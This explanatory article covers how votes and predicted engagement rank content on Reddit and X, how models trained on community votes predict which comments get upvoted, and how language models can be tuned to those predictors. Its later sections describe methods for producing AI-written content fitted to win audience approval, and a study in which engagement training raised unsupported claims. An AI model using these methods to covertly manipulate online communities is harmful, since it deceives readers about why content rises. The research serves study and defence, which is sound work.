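# Gaming recommendation systems with learned models of what communities reward

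## How votes and predicted engagement decide what people see

A recommendation system is software that chooses which posts, videos or comments a visitor to a website sees, and in what order. Large platforms depend on these systems because their users post far more than anyone could read. A ranking rule, which may be a one-line formula or a large trained model, sets the order based on engagement, meaning any user action the platform counts, such as a like, vote, reply or click. Gaming a recommendation system means pushing content up that order for reasons the audience would reject if it knew them. People have long done this with bought and automated votes. They can now also do it by writing or selecting content to suit the predictions of community preference models, which are AI models that researchers train to predict what a particular online community will upvote.

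### Ranking by votes

Reddit is a discussion site made up of communities, or subreddits, each with its own topic and moderators and a name that begins with "r/". When a user submits a post to a subreddit, the first members to see it vote it up or down, and its score is the number of upvotes minus the number of downvotes. Reddit ranks posts on the community's page by score and age. Higher-ranked posts get more readers, some of whom vote too. A post that does very well in its community can also appear on a site-wide page, where people who have never visited the community will see it.

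Reddit used to publish the code of its main ranking rule, "hot". Miller (2015), in *Deriving the Reddit Formula*, gave the rule in a form that, for any post with more upvotes than downvotes, comes to this:

hot value = log10(score) + (posting time in seconds ÷ 45,000)

Reddit sorted posts by the sum of a posting-time value and the base-10 logarithm of the post's score, highest first. Posting time was counted from 7:46:43 a.m. on 8 December 2005. For the logarithm, a score of 10 earned one point, 100 earned two and 1,000 earned three.

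Since 45,000 seconds is 12.5 hours, a post gets one point more than another for being 12.5 hours newer or for having ten times the score. A post with a score of 1,000 posted at 9 a.m. therefore ties with a post with a score of 100 posted at 9:30 that evening.

| Score | Points from votes | Age the votes offset |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | none |
| 10 | 1 | 12.5 hours |
| 100 | 2 | 25 hours |
| 1,000 | 3 | 37.5 hours |
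| 10,000 | 4 | 50 hours |

The first ten votes count for as much as the next ninety, and those ninety for as much as the next nine hundred. Reddit's programmers intended this. Blender, the 3D-graphics project, hosts a copy of the functions on its site, with a comment explaining that the logarithm gives the first votes more weight.

The current time appears nowhere in the formula, which looks odd for a rule that is supposed to let old posts sink. Miller's explanation is that nothing sinks: a post's value stays put unless its votes change, and each new post starts higher than the ones before it. He also asked whether the formula makes sense as a way of serving readers. Suppose readers reload the page at random moments, on average once every S seconds. The chance that a given reader has not yet seen a story t seconds old is then e^(−t/S). Count a new story the reader likes as +1, a new story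 the reader dislikes as −1 and a story already seen as 0, and estimate the chance of liking from the upvotes U and downvotes D so far. The expected value of showing the story comes out as

(U − D) ÷ (U + D + 2) × e^(−t/S)

Reddit's formula can be rescaled, without changing the order of posts, to match the logarithm of this expression with S at 19,543 seconds, or one visit every 5.43 hours, except that Reddit's version does not divide by total votes. It therefore treated a post with 100 upvotes and no downvotes the same as a post with 600 upvotes and 500 downvotes, since both have a score of 100. Miller's expression gives the first about 0.98 and the second about 0.09 before any discount for age. Reddit's published formula thus favoured posts that drew many votes, even when a large share of the voters disliked them.

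Under what was apparently an earlier version of the code, a handful of downvotes in the first minutes could bury a post. In that version, reproduced on Coderwall, a site for programmers' tips, the time term takes the sign of the score. A post whose score fell to zero or below therefore lost all credit for being recent and ranked below every post with a positive score, however old. In Miller's version, which he says reflects a recent change, the sign applies to the logarithm instead, so a score of −10 lowers a post's ranking by one point, the same as posting it 12.5 hours earlier.

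### What an audit found on r/popular

Reddit's formula has changed, and outsiders can no longer simply read it. Platforms keep such rules secret partly to protect their intellectual property and partly to prevent manipulation, as Chan, Choi and colleagues acknowledge in *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2026). They audited r/popular by watching the feed from outside and inferring its behaviour. The feed gathered trending posts from nearly all communities and showed everyone the same order, which Reddit had said was based on a "hot" calculation and some measures of post and discussion quality. The researchers recorded the top 100 posts every two minutes from March 2022 to February 2023. From the 134,661 posts they saw, they drew a random 10,000, which came from 694 communities and stayed in the top 100 for about six hours on average.

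They then estimated which quantities were associated with a post remaining near the top of the page two minutes later. The table gives the change in the odds of staying associated with doubling each quantity, with the others held fixed.

| Doubling of | Top 50 | Top 25 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes in the last 10 minutes | +161% | +125% | +75% |
| Total comments | +92% | +105% | +84% |
| Comments in the last 10 minutes | +19% | +24% | +28% |
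| Age | −39% | −39% | −43% |
| Score | −48% | −53% | −57% |

The last row is surprising because, at equal age and equal recent activity, a post with twice the score had roughly half the odds of holding its place. Fresh votes were still among the strongest predictors of staying, so this result doesn't show that upvotes hurt. Chan and colleagues suspect that score is a proxy for something they did not measure. Audience exhaustion is one plausible candidate, because if two posts are now drawing votes at the same rate, the one with the higher score has probably already reached more of its potential audience.

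Correlations like these cannot show whether comments cause a post to rise or just accompany its rise. To better isolate the effect of comments, the researchers grouped moments when posts were about equally likely to get a burst of comments, based on age, title, rank and earlier activity, and compared the posts that got one with those that did not. A burst of more than 11 comments in ten minutes raised the odds of moving up the feed by about 11% and cut the odds of moving down by about 12%. It also raised the odds of appearing in the top 10 two minutes later by about 18%, or about 28% for bursts of 24 or more comments. The researchers found little evidence that bursts affected whether posts stayed in the top 25 or top 50.

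A post's rank also affected how many comments it received. Moving up by at least one place led to about 8% more comments over the next two minutes, and moving up five or more places led to about 10% more. Commenting declined steadily from rank 2 to rank 80 and then dropped sharply. Because comments also raise a post's rank, an early boost can lead to further gains. The audit also found that a higher share of toxic or moderator-removed comments had no meaningful effect on whether a post rose or fell, though a very high share somewhat raised its odds of being in the top 10.

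These results are observational, and the models leave much unexplained. The model of movement up and down the feed accounts for only a small part of what happened (its fit is 0.043, where 1 is perfect). The direction of the findings is still credible, because recent activity was important in every analysis, as one would expect of a trending page.

Reddit has meanwhile been moving away from r/popular, one of its two site-wide feeds. In December 2025 its chief executive, Steve Huffman, said that the page "sucks" and mainly showed what the most active users liked, according to The Express Tribune's *Reddit plans to retire r/popular in favor of personalized feeds* (2025). Reddit planned to make personalized feeds the default instead. In February 2026 it announced that it would also sideline r/all, the other site-wide feed, according to Nerdist's *REDDIT Officially Drops r/all from the Platform*.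 In late October it began splitting the home page into two tabs. According to Oberoi's *Reddit is taking a page out of TikTok's book* (2026), "Following" holds only posts from communities the user has joined, while "For You" mixes those with recommendations from elsewhere, so someone who frequents r/Android might see a post from r/Samsung without having joined it.

### Ranking by predicted engagement

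A personalised feed ranks posts separately for each reader, according to what a model expects that reader to do. The clearest public account of such a system comes from X (formerly Twitter), which released the code for its For You feed on 20 January 2026 (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*, 2026). X updated the code in May, and the accompanying notes describe how it works (X, 2026).

When someone opens the app, the system first gathers candidate posts. Some come from accounts the reader follows. Others come from the whole site, through a model that turns the reader's history and every post into lists of numbers and picks the posts whose numbers match the reader's best. Filters then throw out duplicates, old posts, posts the reader has already seen and anything from blocked or muted accounts. A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots, takes the reader's past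 engagement and estimates, for each surviving post, the probability that this reader will take each of 15 actions. The list includes liking, replying, reposting, sharing, lingering on the post and following its author, and also marking it "not interested", muting or blocking the author and reporting the post. One line of arithmetic combines the estimates:

final score = Σ (weight × predicted probability of the action)

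The sum runs over all the actions. X's "final score" differs from a Reddit score, which counts votes. Likes, reposts and shares have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones, so a post that many readers would enjoy can still rank low for a reader who seems likely to block its author. The system then lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author, adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the reader does not follow, and shows the top-ranked posts after a final check for spam and violent material.

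The notes don't include the weights, which can change which post ranks higher even when the predictions stay the same. Suppose a like has a weight of 1, a reply 10 and a block −50. For a certain reader, the model predicts a 10% chance of a like, 1% of a reply and 0.1% of a block on a calm post, which gives a score of 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.15. For a provocative post it predicts 12%, 5% and 2%, which gives 0.12 + 0.50 − 1.00 = −0.38, so the calm post ranks higher. If the weight on a block were −10 instead, the calm post would score 0.19 and the provocative post 0.42, so the provocative post would rank higher.

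X's engineers say they have removed "every single hand-engineered feature" from the system, so nobody writes a rule such as "favour posts with photographs" and any such preference has to come from what the model learned about readers. An earlier release of Twitter's code included numerical weights. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* noted that predicted negative feedback had a high weight, but also that platforms often adjust such numbers and that the file had already changed once since its release. Researchers disagree about how much the newer release reveals. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* questioned whether a partial release would settle the old complaints about whose posts X favours. Other platforms use the same general method. Meta says Facebook's Feed relies on signals and prediction models, and Reddit rebuilt the "Best" sort of its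 home feed around machine learning, according to Social Media Today.

### Two ways to game a ranking

A fake vote is one cast through a bought, automated or duplicate account to change a ranking. Under the old Reddit formula, fake votes have the most effect early, while a post's score is low. Nine extra votes are worth 12.5 hours of freshness to a post with a score of 1, but only about three minutes to a post with a score of 1,000. Fake votes affect a feed like X's less directly, because it ranks posts using predictions about each reader rather than a public tally. X's May 2026 version does fetch engagement counts for candidate posts, so fake likes may still have some influence, but the notes do not describe how the system uses those counts.

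Fitted content manipulates a ranking without faking engagement. Someone writes or picks a post because a model predicts that a particular audience will reward it. Real users then vote for it, reply to it or share it of their own accord, so the numbers used for ranking are accurate, and a platform that searches for fake accounts may find none. On a site ranked by votes, the aim is a high score from the community's own members. On a feed ranked by predictions, the aim is a post that raises the likelihood of replies and shares but not of blocks.

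The boundary between gaming and ordinary writing is blurry, since anyone who learns what an audience likes fits their content to it to some degree. Writing becomes gaming when what earns the votes differs from what voters think they are rewarding. Readers who upvote a first-hand account of an illness believe a real patient wrote it. If a program invented the patient because a model rated such stories highly, they upvoted it because of a false belief.

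This second method has become a concern because models can now predict better than chance which comments a community will upvote. In *VASTU*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026) built a set of these models from Reddit comments. They point out that such a model can also rank candidate replies by predicted approval in that community, and warn that malicious actors could misuse the methods to "game recommendation systems or artificially inflate content visibility by reverse-engineering community preferences".

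## Predicting what a community will upvote

To build a community preference model, researchers collect a community's past comments and their scores, label some comments as rewarded and others as unrewarded, and train a model to tell the two groups apart. They then test it on comments left out of training. In VASTU, for example, Goyal and colleagues followed these steps to compare several kinds of model on the same data.

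### Turning votes into labels

VASTU contains 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits, three each for gaming, science, questions and answers, advice, and politics. The subreddits range from r/AskHistorians, where members expect rigorous answers in a neutral tone, to r/2007scape, a gaming community where jokes and jargon are the norm. The comments date from May 2016 to February 2017, a period for which usable data was available from earlier research on content moderation. The team removed deleted comments, comments by banned users, official notices from moderators, comments by probable bots, and anything of five tokens (words or pieces of words) or fewer.

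Fifty net upvotes might be routine in a large subreddit and remarkable in a small one, so the team ranked each comment against others from the same subreddit. They labeled comments above the 95th percentile of score "high" and those below the 70th "low", then drew 2,500 of each from every subreddit. They dropped the comments in between to get a cleaner contrast, but this also makes the test easier than a live comment section, where middling comments are common.

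These labels don't account for how many people saw a comment. One posted in the first minutes of a discussion has hours to gather votes, while one posted the next day may have almost no readers. Other researchers have tried to correct for this by comparing items in pairs. In *Judging a Book by Its Cover*, Weissburg, Kumar and Dhillon (2022) paired Reddit posts from the same subreddit posted within 30 minutes of each other. They kept a pair only if one post's score was at least double the other's and at least 20 points higher. Their model picked the higher-scoring post from the titles alone in 58% of pairs in r/funny and 76% in r/relationships, with the other 14 communities in between. Jokes and pictures were the hardest to predict.

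For comments, Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024), in *COMPO*, took two replies to the same question and kept the pair only if the later reply had the higher score, by a factor of at least two. The later reply had less time to collect votes, so its lead is better evidence that readers preferred it. The team gathered more than a million such pairs from 187 subreddits and used them to train a reward model, which is a model that gives a text a number. For each pair, training reduces this quantity:

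loss = −log σ(f(preferred reply) − f(other reply))

Here f is the score the model gives a reply, and σ converts the difference between two scores into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the model scores the preferred reply further above the other. On new pairs, the reward model scored the preferred reply higher 63% to 66% of the time, depending on the topic area. Adding the subreddit's name to the input raised this accuracy by at most 1.2 percentage points.

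Some researchers label comments with absolute cut-offs. *HotComment* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used comments from two Chinese news sites and the video site Bilibili. It counted a comment as popular if it was among the 15 most liked on its article or video and had either more than 2,000 likes or more than a tenth of the top comment's likes. It counted a comment as unpopular if it had ten likes or fewer despite being posted on the same day as the article or video. The same-day rule keeps late comments out of the unpopular group, though a comment can also have few likes because nobody scrolled down to it. The team trained a separate model for each platform, reasoning that standards for a good comment differ between sites.

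### How the models compare

Goyal and colleagues trained their models on 80% of the VASTU comments and tested them on the other 20%. Their main measure was AUROC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen high comment above a randomly chosen low one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

The simplest models in the comparison combine measurements of the text, such as politeness, readability, sentiment and toxicity. Encoders are language models that turn a text into numbers instead of writing a reply. The team fine-tuned two of them, BERT and the newer ModernBERT, by continuing their training on the labelled comments. It also fine-tuned two small text-generating models, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B, to answer "high" or "low". It put the same question to three OpenAI models in a prompt, without further training.

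| Model | Training on VASTU | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted toxicity score | none | 0.45 |
| GPT-5-mini, best prompt | none | 0.57 |
| DialogRPT | none | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o, shown the subreddit's description and the parent comment | none | 0.62 |
| Logistic regression on text measurements | one model for all subreddits | 0.65 |
| Logistic regression on text measurements | one model per subreddit | 0.69 |
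| Qwen3-4B, shown the description and parent comment | fine-tuned | 0.70 |
| Gemma-3-4B, shown the description and parent comment | fine-tuned | 0.71 |
| ModernBERT | one model for all subreddits | 0.73 |
| ModernBERT | one model per subreddit | 0.74 |

The first row shows how well upvotes can be predicted by assuming that communities reward whatever isn't toxic, using the inverted score of an existing toxicity detector. The inverted score did slightly worse than guessing, so the highly upvoted comments in this data were, if anything, a little more toxic than the rest.

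DialogRPT is an earlier model that Gao, Zhang and colleagues trained on Reddit data in 2020 to predict comment scores across the site. In VASTU it did better than chance but worse than logistic regression, a much simpler method that had the advantage of being trained on VASTU's own labels. Learning what scores well across Reddit apparently helps only a little in predicting what scores well in one subreddit.

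Including the parent comment, the one being replied to, made a large difference to the small models. Gemma-3-4B scored 0.65 with the comment alone, 0.66 with the subreddit's name and description added, and 0.71 with the parent comment as well. A reply such as "only if you like paying tax twice" is impossible to judge without knowing what came before it. Goyal and colleagues report no such test for ModernBERT, so their approach may be able to score above 0.74.

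None of this is expensive. The team ran its open models on servers with three graphics processors each and spent about $250 on OpenAI's models. It has published the code and data.

### Why one model per community helps, and how much

The same feature of a comment can help it in one community and hurt it in another. Goyal and colleagues measured how far each group of features pushed the predictions of one of their simpler models up or down. Supportive, polite language raised predictions more than any other group in the advice subreddits (+0.121) but lowered them in gaming (−0.056) and science (−0.048). Talking about oneself raised them in advice (+0.098) and lowered them in science (−0.070). Asking questions raised them in the question-and-answer communities and lowered them in advice.

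The tone of a comment beginning "I'm sorry, I went through this last year" would help it in r/personalfinance and hurt it in r/askscience. A single logistic regression trained on all 15 subreddits gives that tone the same weight in every community, so the weight will be wrong for at least one of them.

For the better models, though, the advantage of local training is small. It added 0.04 for logistic regression but only 0.01 for ModernBERT, whose results varied by about 0.04 between subreddits. ModernBERT probably gains less because a strong encoder can often identify the community from the words. A comment about mortgage overpayments, for example, probably did not come from a gaming forum. The pooled model also trains on 15 times as much data. VASTU's results suggest that training on votes from the communities in question matters a lot, and that splitting the data by community adds a little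 more.

### What an AUROC of 0.74 means in practice

An AUROC of 0.74 sounds fairly good. To see what it would mean for someone choosing comments, suppose that the model's scores for high comments and for low comments both follow a normal distribution with the same spread, and that the two averages lie d standard deviations apart. The difference between a random high comment's score and a random low comment's score is then also normal, with mean d and standard deviation √2. The chance that this difference is positive is the AUROC:

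AUROC = Φ(d ÷ √2)

Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies less than x standard deviations above its mean. An AUROC of 0.74 gives d = √2 × 0.643, or about 0.91, so the average high comment scores a little under one standard deviation above the average low comment, and the two groups overlap heavily.

VASTU's test set is half high and half low, but real comment sections are nothing like that. The high class is the top 5% of comments and the low class is the bottom 70%, so high comments make up 5 in every 75 of the two classes together, or about 7%. (An appendix to the paper describes the low class as the bottom 30%, which would make it 14%, but the main text puts it below the 70th percentile.)

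If 67 of 1,000 comments are high and the other 933 are low, about 21 of the 100 that the model scores highest will be high. That is three times as many as a random 100 would contain, but the other 79 are low, and 46 of the 67 high comments are among the 900 not picked. The table shows the same calculation for other values of AUROC.

| AUROC | Gap between the classes, in standard deviations | High comments among the top 100 of 1,000 |
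|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (guessing) | 0 | 7 |
| 0.59 (DialogRPT) | 0.32 | 11 |
| 0.62 (best prompted model) | 0.43 | 13 |
| 0.71 (Gemma-3-4B with parent comment) | 0.78 | 19 |
| 0.74 (ModernBERT, one per subreddit) | 0.91 | 21 |
| 0.90 (hypothetical) | 1.81 | 41 |

Even these figures overstate the model's performance, because they leave out the quarter of comments between the 70th and 95th percentiles. If the model's scores for those comments fall halfway between its scores for the other two groups, only about 14 of its top 100 picks would be above the 95th percentile, compared with 5 of 100 comments picked at random.

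When Goyal and colleagues defined "high" as the top 1% of comments, ModernBERT's AUROC rose to 0.79, since the most upvoted comments stand out more. It fell to 0.70 when they used the top 10%. But comments in the top 1% are much rarer, so by the same arithmetic, only about 6 of the model's 100 highest-ranked comments would belong to that group, despite the higher AUROC.

A platform that used the model to decide which comments readers see would make many mistakes, but a threefold gain may satisfy someone who only wants to improve their odds and can post many times.

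### Where prompted models go wrong

The prompted models in VASTU failed most often by rejecting comments that the community had liked. With a plain prompt, they marked more than 80% of the high comments as low. To find out why, the researchers read 150 of GPT-4o's mistakes, ten from each subreddit, along with the model's written reasoning.

Many of the comments GPT-4o rejected were short. It treated brevity as a lack of effort, although communities often upvote one-line replies. It also marked comments down for swearing, even where swearing was normal and not aimed at anyone. It took jokes literally or dismissed them as off-topic, and it called inside references in gaming subreddits irrelevant. The comments it wrongly approved often sounded knowledgeable but were wrong or missed the point, as happened in expert communities such as r/AskHistorians.

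Goyal and colleagues suspect that safety training has taught these models to equate "desirable" with "sanitised". That may partly explain the 80% figure, but the prompt is a simpler explanation. It asked whether a comment would land in the top 5% of upvotes, while half of the comments in the test were high. A model that took the question literally would rarely answer "high", so it would miss most of the high comments even if it understood Reddit well.

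The gap in AUROC may be a little inflated too. The researchers note that the language models gave yes-or-no answers instead of probabilities. If they calculated AUROC from those answers, the scores don't reflect whether the prompted models could tell which of their "high" predictions were more likely to be right. Under the normal distributions assumed above, ModernBERT's AUROC would fall from 0.74 to about 0.68 if it could only answer yes or no, which is closer to GPT-4o's 0.62 but still higher.

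There is separate evidence that language models misjudge what earns votes. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, collected 1.17 million answers from Reddit, Quora and Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, and ranked each answer against others to the same question. They asked models from the DeepSeek, Claude, GPT and Llama families to write answers aimed at four levels of engagement. When aiming for higher engagement, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step justification. Among real answers, higher engagement was associated with emotion and memorable phrasing, and weakly associated with less explicit reasoning.

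The researchers also trained a predictor on the generated answers, to capture what each model treats as engaging, and applied it to real answers. Its rankings correlated with real engagement at between −0.04 and −0.10, slightly worse than chance. Like GPT-4o in VASTU, these models seem to mistake effort for appeal.

VASTU's prompted models are now old, and GPT-5-mini is also a small model. *Community-Aware Assessment of Social Textual Engagement and Resonance* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested later models on 1,485 videos from a large video platform. Ten professional content reviewers had rated the videos, using popular viewer comments as part of the evidence, and judged 28% of them good or excellent. The prompted models made the opposite mistake here and called too many videos good. Claude Opus 4.5, without extended reasoning, recognised 99.5% of the good videos, but only 31% of the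 videos it called good were good, compared with 28% if it had called every video good. GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning did better, recognising 90% of the good videos, and 40% of the videos it called good were good.

The team's own model, fine-tuned from a much smaller one with 8 billion parameters, found 71% of the good videos and was right 60% of the time when it called a video good. These labels are expert ratings, not votes, so the test does not show how the newer models would do on VASTU. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also released stronger models since. But the errors suggest that the models fail less because they are too harsh or too generous than because they don't know what a particular audience counts as good.

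Fine-tuning also beat prompting on a different task, at least when the prompted models were older ones. In *Can LLMs Simulate Social Media Engagement?*, Qiu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) predicted whether a user of X would repost a popular post, quote it, or write a new post on the same subject. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. Fine-tuned BERT reached 57%, and the best prompted model, DeepSeek-R1, reached 53%.

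### Causes and correlates

A model can predict votes well from features that don't cause them. In r/pics, Weissburg and colleagues found that their model gave the most weight to title words such as "married", "diagnosed" and "lbs", because the community likes photographs that come with a personal story of recovery or weight loss. Adding "diagnosed" to the title of a sunset picture would presumably not help. Such correlates are enough to pick the likely winner from a set of finished posts, but rewriting a post to earn more votes requires knowing what causes people to upvote it.

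Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Language of Approval*, tried to separate the effect of a post's wording from the effect of its author's record. They started from 11 million posts in 100 subreddits between May and September 2020. They counted a post as highly upvoted if it was in the top quarter for its subreddit and month, and compared it with posts from the same subreddit and day that were in the bottom half. They then grouped posts that had about the same chance of success based on how often the author had posted, the usual score of those posts, how many of them moderators had removed, and the age of the account. Within those groups, they estimated how much each feature of the language changed the odds of a high score.

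Posts that opened a broad discussion had 43% higher odds of a high score than narrow requests for help. The odds rose by 40% for each standard deviation of readability and fell by 29% with a higher proportion of questions. If a post has a 25% chance of a high score, 43% higher odds bring it to about 32%, and 29% lower odds bring it to about 19%. Most other effects were much smaller. Hedging words such as "maybe" lowered the odds by about 3%, and references to family raised them by about 1%.

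Toxicity lowered the odds by about 5%, whereas in VASTU highly upvoted comments were slightly more toxic. But VASTU compared comments without controlling for other factors, while *The Language of Approval* looked at posts, in other communities and a later year, and controlled for the author's record and the rest of the wording. An angry comment may do well because it responds to something people are angry about, while the anger itself contributes nothing.

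The study's causal claims assume that no unmeasured factor affects both the wording and the votes, which nobody can check. The researchers calculated that a hidden factor could eliminate their main effects only if it accounted for more than 15% of the variation that the other factors leave unexplained. The strongest factor they measured accounted for about 12%, and they call a hidden factor of the required size implausible. I would be less sure, because they measured neither the pictures in the posts nor how interesting the news was, and either could easily matter more than the author's past record. They also didn't test the effects by rewriting posts and showing readers both versions. The large effects, for framing, clarity and questions, are probably real, but their exact size is uncertain, and the effects of 1% or 2% could easily be spurious.

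The same features can also be used for prediction. A single model for all 100 subreddits reached an AUROC of 0.654, while separate models for each subreddit averaged 0.726, with r/pcmasterrace above 0.9. Local training helped far more here than it did for ModernBERT, probably because this model was simpler. But in communities built on memes and images, such as r/PrequelMemes and r/selfie, the local model scored 0.10 to 0.17 lower than the shared one. The text of such posts contains little of what people are voting on, and a small local data set gives the model even less to learn from.

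### What the text leaves out

Goyal and colleagues list several influences on a comment's score that VASTU does not measure, including its posting time, its position in the thread, and people's tendency to upvote comments that already have upvotes. These influences tend to reinforce one another, as rank and comments did in Chan and colleagues' audit of r/popular.

As a result, two equally good comments can get different labels in VASTU. Because some labels depend partly on luck, no model that sees only the text could reach an AUROC of 1. The highest AUROC such a model could reach is unknown. If luck has a large effect, 0.74 may be close to the limit, and better language models will add little. Otherwise, there is plenty of room for improvement. One way to find out would be to add timing and position to the model and measure how much the AUROC improves, which VASTU leaves for future work.

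Weissburg and colleagues contrast two earlier studies of how closely popularity follows quality. In 2006, Salganik, Dodds and Watts found that the best content rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but that it was hard to predict how well everything in between would do. In 2015, Stoddard estimated the quality of posts on Reddit and Hacker News after allowing for how many people had seen them, and found that quality and popularity were closely related. However, Stoddard concentrated on posts that had ranked highly, so his result may not hold for the many that went unnoticed.

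In *The Language of Approval*, accounts less than 90 days old also had about 6% lower odds of a high score than established ones, after controlling for the other factors the researchers measured. Clear writing helped new accounts more than established ones, so it can make up for some of the disadvantage.

Tastes also change, and VASTU does not show how well a model trained on one year's votes predicts the next year's, because Goyal and colleagues mixed comments from all nine months in the training and test sets. The estimates in *The Language of Approval* were fairly stable between the first and second halves of its five months, with a correlation of 0.76, but that is a short time in the life of an online community. Anyone fitting content to a subreddit today would need recent votes, which have become harder to get. Kumar and colleagues used an archive collected in April 2023, which they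 describe as the last licensed public set of Reddit data.

Once people begin responding to a post, models can use those reactions along with its text to predict its popularity. *Benchmarking Multi-Modal Graph-based Social Media Popularity Prediction* (2026) tested how well language models forecast a post's eventual popularity from its early spread. Prompting without examples did worst. A fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model did better when given a longer period of early responses, and a second, slightly larger model showed some of the same improvement. Manipulators can fake these early reactions, and researchers have measured the effect by adding votes to randomly chosen posts.

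## Writing content to fit the prediction

A community preference model can only rate existing text, so people pair it with a language model to produce new text. They can do this in three ways. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n drafts and the poster publishes the one the predictor rates highest. In fine-tuning on past winners, developers continue training the language model on posts that did well, so that its drafts start to resemble them. In reinforcement learning, a reward model rates the language model's output, and repeated training makes highly rated kinds of text more likely. Reinforcement learning fits text to the predictor most closely, so it offers the largest gains and the greatest risk of copying the predictor's mistakes. Best-of-n selection fits text to the predictor least closely.

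### Choosing among drafts

Best-of-n selection requires no extra training of the language model. Its gain depends on how much the drafts differ, how many there are, and how closely the predictor's ratings follow readers' reactions. Suppose that the drafts' real appeal and the predictor's ratings both follow normal distributions, that appeal has a standard deviation of s, and that the correlation between the two is r. On average, publishing the top-rated draft instead of a random one then gains

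gain = r × s × m(n)

where m(n) is the average value of the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two drafts, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

Researchers more often report pairwise accuracy, which is how often a predictor picks the better of two texts. Under the same assumptions,

pairwise accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r) ÷ π

An accuracy of 57%, which a Meta model described below achieved, corresponds to a correlation of 0.22. An accuracy of 65%, about what Kumar and colleagues reached on Reddit replies, corresponds to 0.45. The table shows the resulting gains, measured in standard deviations of the drafts' appeal.

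| Drafts | 57% accuracy | 65% accuracy | Perfect predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.70 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 0.55 | 1.14 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 1.47 | 3.24 |

A predictor that is wrong 43% of the time still gives about a fifth of the gain of a perfect one. Each extra draft helps less than the one before, but drafts cost almost nothing to produce, and readers never see the rejected ones.

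Selection cannot improve on the best draft the language model writes. If all ten drafts sound like press releases, the selected one will too. This matters because the models that Zhang and colleagues tested misjudged what makes an answer engaging. The r/changemyview experiment, covered in the next section, used best-of-n selection on real Reddit users.

### Fine-tuning on past winners

Anyone with thousands of examples of what a community rewarded can fine-tune a language model on them. The community has already selected the examples, so this method needs no separate predictor.

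In *Characterizing AI Manipulation Risks in Brazilian YouTube Climate Discourse*, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two copies of Llama-3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on comments under Brazilian videos about climate change. They trained one copy on the 10% of comments with the most likes and the other on randomly chosen comments. When both copies wrote emotional comments, the first got an estimated 7.25 likes per comment and the second 2.20.

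The researchers never posted the generated comments, so they estimated the likes. For each one, they found the real comment in their collection that was closest in meaning and used its like count. When they averaged the two or three closest matches instead, the advantage shrank from more than three times to about two, but with four or five matches it was about three times again. A few very popular comments can probably swing an estimate like this.

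The method is also somewhat circular, because a model trained on well-liked comments will write text that resembles them, and the estimate is higher for text that does. The experiment is therefore good evidence that fine-tuning changes the writing in the intended direction, but weak evidence that viewers would respond.

Dong and colleagues also trained models on comments that accept climate change, deny it, or express extreme denial. The estimated likes were 3.23 for the acceptance model, 1.91 for the denial model and 2.37 for the extreme denial model. The researchers warn that the extreme denial model could write highly engaging misinformation, but its estimate was barely above the 2.20 for the model trained on random comments.

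Developers can fine-tune a model on content that has already succeeded and use a reward model to predict what will succeed. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) tested these techniques separately and together. The fine-tuning used the 9,000 most persuasive dialogues from an earlier study. The reward model was trained on 56,283 conversations about 707 political issues to predict, at each turn, how much the conversation would change the other person's belief. The study found that training for persuasion could make models substantially more persuasive.

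### Training on a simulated audience

Past votes do not show how people would react to a new draft. El and Zou (2025) simulated that reaction in *Moloch's Bargain*. For the social media task, two open models with 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, read a news article and each wrote two posts about it, with instructions to aim for the most likes while staying faithful to the facts. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then played 20 readers with short biographies, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and the embittered actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. Each reader explained what they thought of the posts and chose one to like.

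El and Zou trained the writer in two ways. In the first, they fine-tuned it on the post that most readers chose. In the second, which they call text feedback, they also trained it to predict the readers' comments. They did the same with sales pitches and campaign statements. Each training run took one or two hours on a single graphics processor.

Simulated readers chose between posts from the trained model and posts from the original. Qwen trained with text feedback won about 57.5% of the time, an excess win rate of 7.5 percentage points over an even split. The share of its posts containing what El and Zou call disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49.

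A post counted as disinformation if the larger GPT-4o judged that it contained a number or statistic that was not in the article. In one case, an article about a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, gave a death toll of at least 78, and the trained model wrote 80. Many people would call that a mistake rather than disinformation. The test also misses false claims that contain no numbers.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers described only by age, sex, education, income, and whether they lived in a city. The table shows all eight results for social media.

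| Model | Simulated readers | Training | Excess win rate (points) | Posts with unsupported numbers, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | biographies | chosen posts | +5.4 | 1.66% → 3.97% |
| Qwen | biographies | text feedback | +7.5 | 1.66% → 4.79% |
| Llama | biographies | chosen posts | +2.8 | 7.78% → 6.64% |
| Llama | biographies | text feedback | +2.4 | 7.78% → 5.53% |
| Qwen | demographics | chosen posts | +2.4 | 2.70% → 2.38% |
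| Qwen | demographics | text feedback | +5.7 | 2.70% → 4.79% |
| Llama | demographics | chosen posts | +5.1 | 5.86% → 4.39% |
| Llama | demographics | text feedback | +5.8 | 5.86% → 5.66% |

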